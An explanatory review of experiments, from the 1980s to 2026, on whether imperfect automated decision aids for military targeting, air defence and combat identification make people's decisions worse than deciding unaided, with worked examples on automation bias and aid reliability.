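# Do Imperfect Automated Decision Aids Make Human Targeting Decisions Worse Than Unaided Ones?

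## What does it mean for an aided decision to be worse than an unaided one?

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information or advice but leaves the decision to them. Some aids follow hand-written rules and others use machine learning. Armed forces use them in targeting, which means choosing what to attack, when, and with what. In March 2026 US forces were using AI to find and choose targets in Iran, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) calls the risk from these aids indirect, because an aid that labels a civilian as a threat causes harm only if someone believes the label and acts on it. The advice is sometimes wrong, so people may decide worse with an imperfect aid than with none.

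Suppose an operator is looking at a battlefield map that shows enemy units in red, friendly battalions in yellow, friendly artillery in green, and the friendly headquarters in blue. The operator must identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. A window beside the map recommends a pairing, but the recommendation is wrong because a different enemy unit is more dangerous. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulation with this layout, which researchers used in a 2007 experiment on imperfect advice.

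The operator might notice the mistake and override it, accept the pairing, or distrust the proposal and choose another wrong pairing. If the window had been blank, the same operator would have compared the distances by eye and might or might not have chosen correctly. The harm done by the wrong proposal is the difference between how often people choose correctly with no proposal and how often they do so with a wrong one. The research is hard to interpret mostly because some studies measured only one of these rates.

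### What the aid does and what is left to the person

Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making*, summarize the choices that military decision aids support as who or what to attack, and where, when and how. The experiments cover three tasks within that range. Identification means establishing what an object is, for instance whether an aircraft is hostile or friendly. The firing decision is whether to shoot at it. Weapon assignment means matching a target with the unit or weapon that should attack it. In DASH 2, a US Air Force exercise held in 2025, developers built software for weapon assignment, which the Air Force calls "match effectors". The U.S. Department of War describes it as finding the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. The operator at the map chooses both a target and a unit to attack it, a combined choice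 called engagement selection.

The tasks are worth separating because their errors have different consequences. A wrong identification can kill friendly troops or civilians. A poor weapon assignment may only waste a missile, but it may also hit a street with a larger warhead than the target required. People may also be much better at one task than another without help, which changes how much an aid could improve or worsen their decisions.

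Aids also differ in how much of the work they do. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a model that splits such work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. Parasuraman and colleagues applied the model to military command in 2007. On the battlefield map, acquisition puts the red and yellow marks on the screen, analysis works out how far each enemy unit is from the headquarters, selection chooses a pairing, and execution sends the order. A designer can automate each stage independently, whether heavily, lightly or not at all. THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles, automates the first three stages fairly heavily and the fourth only slightly, so a person controls the launch.

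Blanchard and Bruun argue that the same hardware can be a decision aid at one moment and an autonomous weapon at the next. Their example is the Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Only the manual mode raises the question of how well an aided person decides.

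An information aid automates only the acquisition and analysis of information. For the operator at the map, it would list the possible pairings with the relevant distances, without suggesting a choice. A recommendation aid also automates selection, by ranking all the pairings, showing the best three, or naming one. Many papers call this "decision automation", a slightly unfortunate label because the person still decides. Researchers were already studying this distinction in 1990, when Crocoll and Coury gave people an air-defence task of identifying and engaging targets. An imperfect aid supplied either information about a target's status or a recommendation about its identity. Parasuraman and colleagues report that wrong advice hurt performance more when it came as a recommendation.

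The boundary is less clear in practice than in the laboratory. An information aid has to filter, and the operator will probably never consider an enemy unit that the filter leaves out. Blanchard and Bruun similarly argue that aids that prioritise targets affect what the user sees and attends to before any decision comes up.

### One hundred decisions

Four quantities are enough to describe how an aid affects accuracy. Reliability, r, is the share of cases in which the aid's advice is correct. Unaided accuracy, U, is the share of decisions people get right on the same task without the aid. Correct-advice accuracy, C, is the share they get right when the aid's advice is correct, and wrong-advice accuracy, W, is the share they get right when it is wrong.

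An aid's reliability depends on the setting and can change quickly. In DASH 2, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The other three quantities describe people and cannot be determined from the aid's specifications.

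Suppose two similar groups of operators each work through the same 100 engagement problems, one with an aid and one without. The aid is right on 80 problems and wrong on 20. The numbers are invented.

| | Aid right (80 problems) | Aid wrong (20 problems) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without the aid | 60 (75%) | 15 (75%) | 75 (U = 75%) |
| Correct decisions with the aid | 72 (C = 90%) | 8 (W = 40%) | 80 (80%) |
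| Change due to the aid | +12 | −7 | +5 |

These operators do worse with the aid on the 20 problems where its advice is wrong. They get 8 right, while people working alone get 15. This is the narrowest meaning of "worse than unaided", and it matters most to someone investigating a particular bad strike, because the aid turned a decision that would probably have been right into a wrong one.

Over all 100 problems, though, the aided group gets 80 right and the unaided group 75, because good advice corrects twelve decisions and bad advice spoils only seven. This result depends on how often the aid is wrong. If it were right on only 60 problems, with C and W unchanged, the aided group would get 54 of those right and 16 of the other 40, for a total of 70. The aid would then make people worse on average as well. The break-even reliability, at which aided and unaided accuracy are equal, lies between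 60% and 80%.

An average can hide who gains from an aid and on which cases. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Earlier work had found that the software either helped or made no difference on average. They found that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on other cases.

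Finally, aided decisions can be worse in the sense that they do more harm. An accuracy score counts all errors equally, whether a target escapes or a missile hits a friendly column. In the table, the unaided group makes 25 errors and the aided group makes 20. Suppose that 2 of the unaided group's errors are attacks on friendly forces or civilians and 23 are missed opportunities, while the aided group makes 5 such attacks and misses 15 opportunities. If an attack on the wrong people is ten times as bad as a missed opportunity, the unaided group's errors add up to 43 units of harm and the aided group's to 65, so the aided group does more harm despite being more accurate. With these numbers, that is true whenever a wrongful attack counts for more than about 2.7 missed opportunities, which seems a low threshold.

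An aid that slightly lowered overall accuracy but prevented most attacks on friendly aircraft might still be worth having. Experimenters can count each type of error, but how much each type matters is a moral and military judgement. If they report only the percentage of correct decisions, readers can't weight the errors by type.

### Why the comparison needs people working alone

Many studies only compare decisions made with correct advice to decisions made with wrong advice. The gap is often large. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion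 was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent.

Those are values of C and W, and without U they are consistent with two opposite interpretations. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 80 percent with no suggestions, good advice didn't help them and bad advice lowered their score by 60 points. If they would have scored 20 percent, bad advice did no harm and good advice raised their score by 60 points. A large gap between C and W shows that people's answers move with the advice, but we need U to tell whether they would have been better off without it.

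The unaided group must also work on the same problems, or a matched set. Aids tend to fail on hard cases (poor images, unusual targets, an enemy trying to deceive), and people find many of those cases hard too. In the invented table, people working alone got 75 percent right on the 20 problems the aid got wrong. If those problems had been harder and people working alone had got only 8 of them right, a W of 40 percent would mean no loss. Comparing W with an overall U can therefore attribute to the aid errors that are due to the difficulty of the problems. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing at random which problems a simulated aid gets wrong.

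Comparing the machine alone with the person alone also doesn't show whether aided decisions are worse. In DASH 3, a later Air Force exercise, 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent of the plans people produced, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This is strong evidence that the software was good at planning, but it doesn't measure how well officers choose when they have the software's plans in front of them. Their performance could be close to the software's or well below it. This matters to the Air Force because, as Major General Robert Claude said after DASH 2, people would still have to check that the machine's plans were viable (Breaking Defense, 2025).

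Research outside the military shows that whether an aided decision counts as worse can depend on the baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In one of them, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 69 percent. The aided decisions were therefore better than those of people alone but worse than the AI's. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent, and the combination 90 percent, better than either.

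Across all 106 experiments, aided people beat unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison on 420 mostly newer papers about generative AI and found the same pattern. Aided people beat people alone by 0.53 and, in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, fell 0.35 short of the better of the two. For targeting, the comparison with people alone is more useful, because handing the decision to the machine is a different policy. Zhou and Greipl argue that the law of armed conflict requires people to make the legal judgements behind an attack, and that the aid's output may inform those judgements but not replace them.

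So the general record gives some reason to expect that aids help on average, but the reason is weak for targeting. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the 2026 analysis excluded rule-based and simulated aids, which many of the military experiments used. It also found that the large gains over unaided people came where the AI performed better than the person, whereas the troubling case is an aid that is less accurate than its user.

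### Names for the errors

A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the operator at the map accepts the bad pairing. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert. In an example from Alberdi and colleagues, software highlights targets on a radar screen. If it fails to highlight one, an experienced operator may miss a target he would have seen without the software. A missing alert like this counts as wrong advice in the calculation of r and W.

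Many of these errors come from automation bias, the tendency to give an aid's output more weight than it deserves or to use it in place of checking the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Not every wrong decision that follows wrong advice is a case of automation bias. In the table, aided operators got 12 of the 20 badly advised problems wrong, but people working alone got 5 of them wrong, so the excess attributable to the aid is 7.

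Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would have been better. It lowers C, which reduces the gains that are supposed to offset the losses on wrong advice. It may explain some of the 8 errors that the aided operators made on good advice. A warning to distrust the aid could therefore both raise W and lower C. If the aid is right four times out of five, each point lost on C cancels the effect of four points gained on W on overall accuracy.

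## What did the battlefield engagement experiment find?

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported the battlefield map experiment in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making* (2007). It measured how well 18 participants chose targets without an automated aid, with correct advice from one and with wrong advice. They made 89 percent of decisions correctly without an aid and 70 percent when the aid was wrong, according to the summary in Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010).

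### The task

The simulation imitated the "sensor-to-shooter" chain, the steps between detecting a target and firing at it. One window showed the map, a second displayed the aid's output and let participants enter their choice of pairing, and a third contained a communications module. The researchers also scored a secondary task, so participants could not give the map all their attention.

Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) used the task again with 100 people in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. They also described its rules, which the designers had drawn up with help from military experts. An enemy unit was more dangerous the closer it was to the friendly headquarters. Only artillery within 20 km of an enemy unit could engage it. If several artillery units were in range, the one closest to the enemy had priority, with ties going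 to the one nearer to headquarters.

Suppose enemy unit E2 is the closest to headquarters. A friendly battalion is 4 km from it, artillery unit A3 is 9 km away and artillery unit A5 is 12 km away. The correct answer is E2-A3, because the battalion isn't allowed to engage and A5 is farther away than A3. Choosing E2-A5 would count as an error, just as choosing the wrong enemy would, even though the target is right.

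The task isn't difficult with a ruler and a few minutes, but people in the 2012 version had ten seconds before a new map replaced the one they were looking at. The map had three enemy units and six artillery units, which made 18 possible pairings, so a guess would rarely be right.

### The four aids

In the manual condition people worked without an aid. The other conditions used one information aid and three recommendation aids, which *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes in order of how much they decided for the user:

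| Aid | What it displayed | What the person still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information list | Possible pairings, with distances between the units and to headquarters | Compare the pairings and choose |
| Ranked list | Every possible pairing, in order of priority | Accept the top pairing or choose another |
| Top three | The three best pairings | Choose one of the three or look elsewhere |
| Single best | One pairing | Accept it or work out another |

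The researchers also varied the aids' reliability, which earlier studies of this kind had held fixed. The aids were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other. These figures were chosen for the simulation and don't indicate how reliable any real targeting system was in 2007 or is now.

The aid was less accurate at both settings than the people using it, who scored 89 percent without it. Participants would have done worse by accepting every recommendation than by ignoring the aid. They had no easy way of knowing this, since they didn't see their own score next to the aid's.

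### Accuracy with wrong advice

Accuracy fell from 89 percent without the aid to 70 percent when its advice was wrong, so errors rose from 11 to 30 in every 100 decisions. Without the aid, people would probably have avoided nearly two-thirds of those 30 errors. But they still got most of the badly advised decisions right, so they weren't simply approving whatever the aid proposed.

The 70 percent figure summarizes an experiment with several aids and two levels of reliability, so it can't be used as the wrong-advice accuracy (W) of any particular aid.

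The comparison with unaided people is sound, however. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) also describe the result as a drop in performance compared with the unaided condition, not just a difference between decisions made on correct and wrong advice. They add that the drop was greatest when the aid gave one specific recommendation.

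The other two recommendation aids also reduced accuracy sharply. This is a little surprising for the ranked list, which showed every pairing, so a user who doubted the top entry could just read down the list. Evidently, showing the alternatives wasn't enough to get people to weigh them properly.

### Accuracy with correct advice

Accounts of the benefits differ slightly. In their abstract, Rovira and colleagues report that reliable aids significantly reduced decision times compared with working alone, but mention no gain in accuracy. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, which Parasuraman co-wrote in the same year, reports that correct advice also improved accuracy. The improvement was larger with recommendations than with the information list, and largest with the single best pairing.

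Both can be true, because people who score 89 percent alone can gain at most 11 points, and an improvement of a few points is hard to establish with 18 participants. The gain in speed is better supported than the gain in accuracy. It also has some military value, because a faster decision shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it, but only a gain in accuracy can offset the errors that wrong advice causes.

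### Did the information list do any harm?

The same 2007 review states that wrong output reduced accuracy only with the recommendation aids, not with the information list. The original paper's abstract contradicts this. Rovira and colleagues report there that wrong output impaired decisions more with the recommendation aids than with the information list at 80 percent reliability, but impaired them with both at 60 percent.

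The abstract is the better source because it reports the two reliability levels separately, while the review covers the whole experiment in one sentence. The review most likely describes the 80 percent condition, on which the two accounts roughly agree, and leaves out the exception at 60 percent. If so, the information list did less harm than the recommendations when the aid was usually right, but it still did harm when the aid was wrong four times in ten.

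Rovira and colleagues advise designers who can't guarantee fully reliable recommendations to give users information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data. That advice holds up reasonably well for an aid that is right most of the time. But the experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that people can safely work from imperfect information as long as nobody tells them what to do with it, which the review's wording could suggest.

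### Why a more reliable aid can cost more per error

Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy more when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent. Parasuraman and his co-authors call this a paradox of automation and attribute it to over-reliance, since people who rarely see an aid fail have less reason to check it.

The finding concerns how much each wrong recommendation lowers accuracy, not the total number of bad decisions. Over 100 decisions, an aid with 80 percent reliability gives 20 wrong recommendations and one with 60 percent reliability gives 40. If, to use invented numbers, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points with the more reliable aid and 15 points with the less reliable one, it would cause 5 extra bad decisions with the first and 6 with the second. Wrong advice from the more reliable aid would cause more bad decisions in total only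 if it lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as wrong advice from the less reliable one.

The result is a reason for caution when testing aids, though it does not justify making them less reliable. A trial that includes frequent errors, to collect enough of them to analyse, may underestimate how badly people handle an error that occurs once in a hundred recommendations. How much worse they would do is a guess, because two reliability levels can show the direction of an effect but not how its size changes as reliability rises. Moreover, 80 percent is far below the reliability a commander would presumably demand.

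The cause of the difference is also somewhat unclear. People using the less reliable aid saw twice as many wrong recommendations in the same number of decisions, so they had more practice at spotting them and more reason to be suspicious.

### Longer sessions and stress

A companion study from 2003 compared 10-minute and 30-minute sessions of a simulated battlefield engagement task. It tested whether imperfect aids, which are meant to reduce stress and workload, might increase them.

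Wrong output lowered accuracy more with a recommendation aid than with an information aid, regardless of session length. This counts against fatigue as the main cause, since the larger loss with recommendations appeared even in ten-minute sessions. Unreliable recommendations also slowed people more than unreliable information did, but only in the long sessions. Participants reported more stress in the longer sessions with an aid.

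People who take longer over a wrong recommendation have presumably noticed that something doesn't fit, since accepting it without thinking would be fast. With a deadline of a few seconds, they may not have enough time left to find the right answer. Thirty minutes is much shorter than a shift in a command post, so the study can't rule out that accuracy would deteriorate after several hours.

### The 2012 experiment with 100 people

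Unlike the summaries of the 2007 experiment, the 2012 experiment provides separate accuracy figures for decisions made without the aid, with correct advice and with wrong advice. The aid named a single best pairing, and participants could click a button to see the distances behind the recommendation before deciding. The display no longer had a communications window.

The experiment was designed to test whether genetic differences affect how people respond to an automated aid's advice. From 795 people whose DNA they had analysed, Parasuraman and colleagues chose 50 with gene variants associated with low activity of the enzyme DBH, and 50 with variants associated with high activity. DBH converts one chemical messenger in the brain, dopamine, into another, norepinephrine. The researchers predicted that the low-activity group would resist wrong advice better.

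| Share of decisions correct | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (U) | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid 80% reliable, advice correct (C) | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Aid 80% reliable, advice wrong (W) | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Aid 80% reliable, all decisions | 89.9% | 87.6% |
| Aid always correct | 94.0% | 93.6% |

The high-activity group did 7 points worse with wrong advice than with none, the same kind of loss as in 2007 but much smaller than the 19 points found then. The low-activity group did slightly better with wrong advice than with none.

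Parasuraman and colleagues report that the high-activity group's accuracy dropped from 90.6 percent with correct advice to 75.4 percent with wrong advice. More than half of that 15-point gap is the benefit of correct advice, and the rest is the harm done by wrong advice. Both groups made more correct decisions with the imperfect aid than without one. When the paper says accuracy fell with an aid that was only 80 percent reliable, it is comparing that aid with one that was always correct.

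People using the aid did better than either they or the aid would have done alone. They were about 83 percent accurate on their own, and accepting every recommendation would have made them 80 percent accurate. With the aid, the two groups scored 88 and 90 percent. An aid slightly less accurate than its user can evidently still improve the user's decisions, provided the user catches most of its errors.

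Even when the aid was always right, people got about 6 percent of decisions wrong. The researchers had told them beforehand that the recommendations were "highly but not perfectly reliable". Some of the errors may have come from overruling good advice, and others from running out of time.

Both groups seldom clicked the button to check the distances when the recommendation was correct. When the recommendation was wrong, the low-activity group clicked more than twice as often as the high-activity group. Nobody could have known in advance which recommendations were wrong, so the people who checked selectively must have already looked at the map, doubted the recommendation, and used the button to confirm their suspicion.

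Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which seriously weakens the comparison with unaided performance. Participants practised for 20 or 40 trials, then did 50 without the aid, 50 with an aid that was always correct, and 200 with the imperfect aid. They therefore had much more experience of the task when they received wrong advice than when they worked alone. If the extra practice raised their accuracy by more than 2.6 points, wrong advice reduced accuracy even in the low-activity group, and reduced it by more than 7 points in the high-activity group. Practice would have to add 5 or 6 points to cancel the aid's overall benefit, which is possible but seems a lot for people who had already trained to a required standard.

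The fixed order may also have made the loss on wrong advice larger, because fifty correct recommendations in a row gave people good reason to trust the aid just before it began to fail. An operator might come to trust a real system in a similar way.

The genetic explanation is much less secure than the accuracy figures. Parasuraman and colleagues say the result should be replicated in a larger sample, and associations between single genes and complex behaviour have a poor record of replication. They suspect that the gene acts through working memory, the ability to hold and update information for a few seconds, but they did not test their participants' working memory. Rovira and two other colleagues later tested working memory in a separate experiment, and wrong advice did most harm to people with lower working memory, according to *PUBLISHED*, a blog post from a Clemson University laboratory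 (catlab, 2016).

### How much weight the 2007 experiment can bear

Eighteen people is a small sample, but the main result is probably too large to be due to chance. If each person saw ten wrong recommendations from one aid and got 70 percent of those decisions right, chance alone would give the group's average a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Real differences between people would increase that somewhat, but a fall of 19 points would still be much larger.

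The evidence for differences between aids is weaker. On the same assumptions, the difference between two aids would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the experiment could easily miss a true difference of that size. The loss was also largest at 80 percent reliability, where an aid produces only half as much wrong advice to study as it does at 60 percent. Readers can be confident that wrong recommendations hurt, fairly confident that they hurt more than wrong information did at 80 percent reliability, and not very confident about how the three recommendation aids rank.

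The researchers placed the aid's errors at random, which makes the comparison with unaided people fair. But real aids don't fail at random. They may fail repeatedly in fog, against a new type of vehicle, or because an enemy has learned to deceive them. Operators might learn to distrust an aid in conditions they can recognise, so its wrong advice would do less damage than in the laboratory. But they may be no better than the aid at spotting a decoy, and several wrong recommendations in a row could do great harm before anyone noticed the pattern.

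Trained officers might do better than the people in the 2012 experiment, who were aged 18 to 28 and were selected for their genes, not their military experience. But some evidence from aviation suggests that expertise does not fully protect people from following bad advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to respond to ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Correct advice from an aid considerably improved the pilots' decisions, while inaccurate advice made their decisions worse than those made without an aid, mainly because pilots followed it even when the physical feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Pilots are not targeting officers, but these pilots were skilled at their task and still showed the same pattern as the participants in the 2012 experiment.

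The task leaves out much of what makes targeting difficult. Every red symbol on the map was an enemy unit, and fixed rules determined the right answer. Participants could fire at the wrong enemy or use the wrong artillery, but they could not mistake a school for a barracks or fire on a friendly battalion. The 19-point loss therefore measures errors in choosing which artillery to fire at which enemy, among targets already identified correctly.

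## Do other firing and weapon-assignment tasks show the same loss?

In the battlefield engagement experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy to 19 points below the unaided level. Other experiments on firing decisions and weapon assignment mostly suggest a similar loss, but few made the same comparison. Some compared one aid with another without testing people working alone. Others included people working alone but averaged results over right and wrong advice, and in some of those the average was higher with the aid.

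### Comparing one aid with another

Crocoll and Coury's 1990 air-defence experiment had an unaided control group and three aided groups, which received status information, recommendations, or both. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information, which agrees with the battlefield result at 80 percent reliability. But this ranking doesn't show how far the recommendation and status groups fell below the control group, or whether the status group fell below it at all.

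In the early 2000s Mary Cummings studied weapon assignment with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. When an urgent target appeared, participants chose which of 8 to 16 missiles already in the air should attack it. One version of the aid filtered the missiles and left the choice to the participant. The other also ranked them and recommended one. Cummings reported automation bias with the ranked recommendation.

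The study can't show that people would have done better alone, because the filtered list is also an aid. To measure unaided performance, Cummings would have needed people to choose from the raw data on every missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose correctly 80 percent of the time with the list, 65 percent with a wrong recommendation, and 60 percent from the raw data. People given the wrong recommendation would then do worse than people given the list, but still better than people with no software, because the recommendation came with some useful filtering.

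### Aircraft that the computer could only guess at

Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, did test people without an aid. The US Army paid for the work while it was planning to automate more of the identification in its Hawk air-defence missile system. Twenty-four people from schools and universities in northern Virginia watched aircraft move down a simulated radar screen and had about a minute to decide whether to shoot each one.

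Participants had four cues to help them tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft: whether the aircraft was flying in a safe corridor, its altitude, its radio frequency, and its reply to an electronic identification signal. Each was correct 60 percent of the time. A fifth cue, the side of the screen on which the aircraft appeared, was correct 76 percent of the time because the enemy airbase lay to the left and the friendly one to the right. The computer's rule did not use this fifth cue, and participants had to learn its value themselves.

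In the manual condition, participants identified every aircraft without advice. In the override condition, the computer labelled every aircraft friendly or hostile, and its label stood unless the participant reversed it. In the screening condition, the computer labelled an aircraft only when at least three of its four cues agreed, and marked the rest as unknown. Every participant worked in all three conditions, and the researchers varied the order, so practice can't distort the comparison as it may have done in the 2012 experiment.

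Chinnis and colleagues concentrated on the aircraft for which the computer's cues were split two against two, about a third of the total. The cues gave the computer no basis for labeling these aircraft, so about half of its labels for them in the override condition were wrong. The best rule for a person was to go by the side of the screen. The table gives the percentage of these aircraft for which the decision matched that rule.

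| Aircraft on the screen at once | Manual | Override | Screening | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 50.0 |
| 15 | 61.3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 50.0 |

The side of the screen was wrong for 24 percent of aircraft, so these percentages don't exactly measure accuracy. When they are converted into correct identifications, the manual and override figures are 63 and 61 percent at the lighter load, and 56 and 58 percent at the heavier one.

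People given labels no more accurate than chance did slightly worse than unaided people when they had time, and slightly better when they were rushed. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the sample is small, and the results at the lighter load are compatible with a loss of 7 points on the measure in the table.

The averages also combine right labels with wrong ones, so a small average loss could easily include a larger loss on wrong labels. Suppose the 3-point drop at the lighter load was real and arose because participants left some labels unchecked. To produce that drop, they would have had to leave about 12 percent unchecked. They would then have made the best decision about 78 percent of the time when the label agreed with it and 66 percent when it didn't. Working alone, they made it 75 percent of the time, so the loss on wrong labels would be 9 points.

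Unaided accuracy was lower at the heavier load, so the labels could reduce it less. A new aircraft appeared every four seconds, and participants working alone probably didn't get to all of them. A neglected aircraft counted as friendly when participants worked alone and kept the computer's guess in the override condition. Either way, the classification was right about half the time.

However, the two conditions produced different kinds of errors. If 100 neglected aircraft have evenly split cues and half are hostile, then in the manual condition all 50 enemies get through and no friendly aircraft is shot down. In the override condition the computer guesses, so about 25 enemies get through and about 25 friendly aircraft are shot down. The researchers paid participants six cents for each aircraft they classified correctly, hostile or friendly, so both outcomes earn the same score, although an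 air-defence commander would not consider them equal.

Only screening held up under the heavier load, with 71 percent against 61 percent for manual work, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This imperfect aid improved on unaided decisions for the aircraft the computer would have had to guess at. The computer gave no advice on those and handled the easier ones, which presumably left people more time for the harder ones.

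### Cues that show where to look

The results that fit least well with the battlefield experiment come from a search task. In 2002 Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman had 24 people search a display for a target and decide whether to fire. Participants could get a cue to the target's location, a cue advising them whether to fire, or both, and the cues were right 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time.

The location cue raised accuracy at every level of reliability, including 50 percent. The fire or no-fire cue barely helped. Having both cues did the most harm when they were right only half the time.

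A cue that is wrong as often as it is right can still help people find a target. If the target could be in any of twenty places, a random pointer would be right 5 percent of the time, so a pointer that is right half the time is very informative. People can also check it easily by looking at the place it indicates. Advice to fire or hold fire, by contrast, has only two possible values. If the two are equally common, advice that is right half the time is no better than chance, and people have no quick way to check it.

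Finding the target may also have been the hard part of the task. Once people found it, they may have known on their own whether to fire, which would explain why even fairly reliable advice on firing helped so little.

This is evidence against the claim that imperfect aids make people less accurate on average. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that wrong advice does harm, because gains from correct cues can outweigh losses from wrong ones even when only half the cues are correct. For example, if people were right 70 percent of the time alone, 95 percent with a correct cue and 60 percent with a wrong one, a cue with 50 percent reliability would raise their average to 77.5 percent.

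*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) found a trade-off of that kind in a later experiment. People searched for objects either unaided or with cues in an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view. The cue was an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target marked, or a picture of the target. For one group, the cues were wrong on 17 percent of trials. The arrow and the map worked better than the picture, both overall and when the cue was correct, but people followed the most effective cue more blindly when it was wrong. The task was visual search with no decision to fire, so it is relevant to how soldiers might find targets but provides little evidence about whether they would shoot the wrong ones.

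### Missed targets and false alarms

A target alert can miss a real target or signal one that isn't there. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, compared aids prone to each failure. They had 24 students act as tank gunners while also operating a ground robot and answering spoken questions. Each 15-minute route had ten enemy targets and ten civilians. Software indicated the direction of enemies with an icon on the screen or a belt of vibrating pads around the waist.

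Both aids were right 60 percent of the time. One flagged all ten enemies but gave eight false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but flagged only two enemies.

Participants using the aid prone to false alarms found 55 to 78 percent of the enemies, depending on how demanding the robot was. The aid flagged every enemy, so they overlooked 22 to 45 percent of the targets it had correctly pointed out. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people with perfectly reliable alerts found more than 80 percent. The false alarms seem to have led some participants to disregard the true ones, a harmful effect of algorithm aversion.

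When the aid was prone to misses, participants found 50 to 61 percent of the enemies. If they found both of the enemies the aid flagged, they found 38 to 51 percent of the eight it did not flag.

That result isn't evidence of a loss, because nobody in the 2008 experiment worked without alerts, and an unaided gunner who was also driving a robot might have found no more. The effect of each type of error also depended on how well people thought they could control their attention. Those who rated themselves as poor at it did better with the aid prone to false alarms, while those who rated themselves highly did better with the aid prone to misses. Chen and Terrence suggest that the first group relied on whatever alerts they had, while the second trusted their own ability to handle several tasks at once.

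The earlier study, from 2007, did include gunners without alerts. Reliable alerts helped gunners find more enemies, but gunners with alerts noticed significantly fewer civilians than those without them. The software never flagged civilians in either study, and a gunner who turns from one flagged direction to the next has less reason to look anywhere else. If the task is to know who is near a target as well as where the target is, even correct alerts can leave a gunner worse informed than they would be without them.

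### Telling friendly soldiers from enemies

In the military, combat identification means working out whether someone or something is friendly, hostile or neutral. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) had 91 students look at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and report whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Some students had no aid, while others had one that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time.

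The researchers distinguished misuse (relying on the aid too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). Misuse was more common, at 27 percent against 13 percent, regardless of how reliable the aid was. If misuse is the share of decisions people got wrong after wrong advice, and disuse the share they got wrong after right advice, then people were correct about 73 percent of the time after wrong advice (W) and 87 percent after right advice (C). On that reading, wrong advice did harm only if unaided people scored above 73 percent on the same slides, and comparing misuse with disuse doesn't show whether they did.

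A higher rate of misuse also doesn't mean that misuse caused most of the errors. On 226 slides, an aid that is right 90 percent of the time gives about 23 wrong answers and 203 right ones. At the rates above, people would make about 6 errors after wrong advice and 26 after right advice. With an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, they would make about 24 errors after wrong advice and 18 after right advice. For a fairly reliable aid, getting people to accept good advice could therefore prevent more errors than getting them to resist bad advice, though some of the errors after good advice may have had nothing to do with distrust.

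For infantry, the usual design is a device on the rifle that signals a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. A reply means the target is a friend, but without one, the target might be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose equipment has failed.

A thesis from the early 2000s, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested such a device with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The device was either always right or right 60 percent of the time. Its reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, but not how many enemies they missed. With only twelve soldiers, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on missed enemies.

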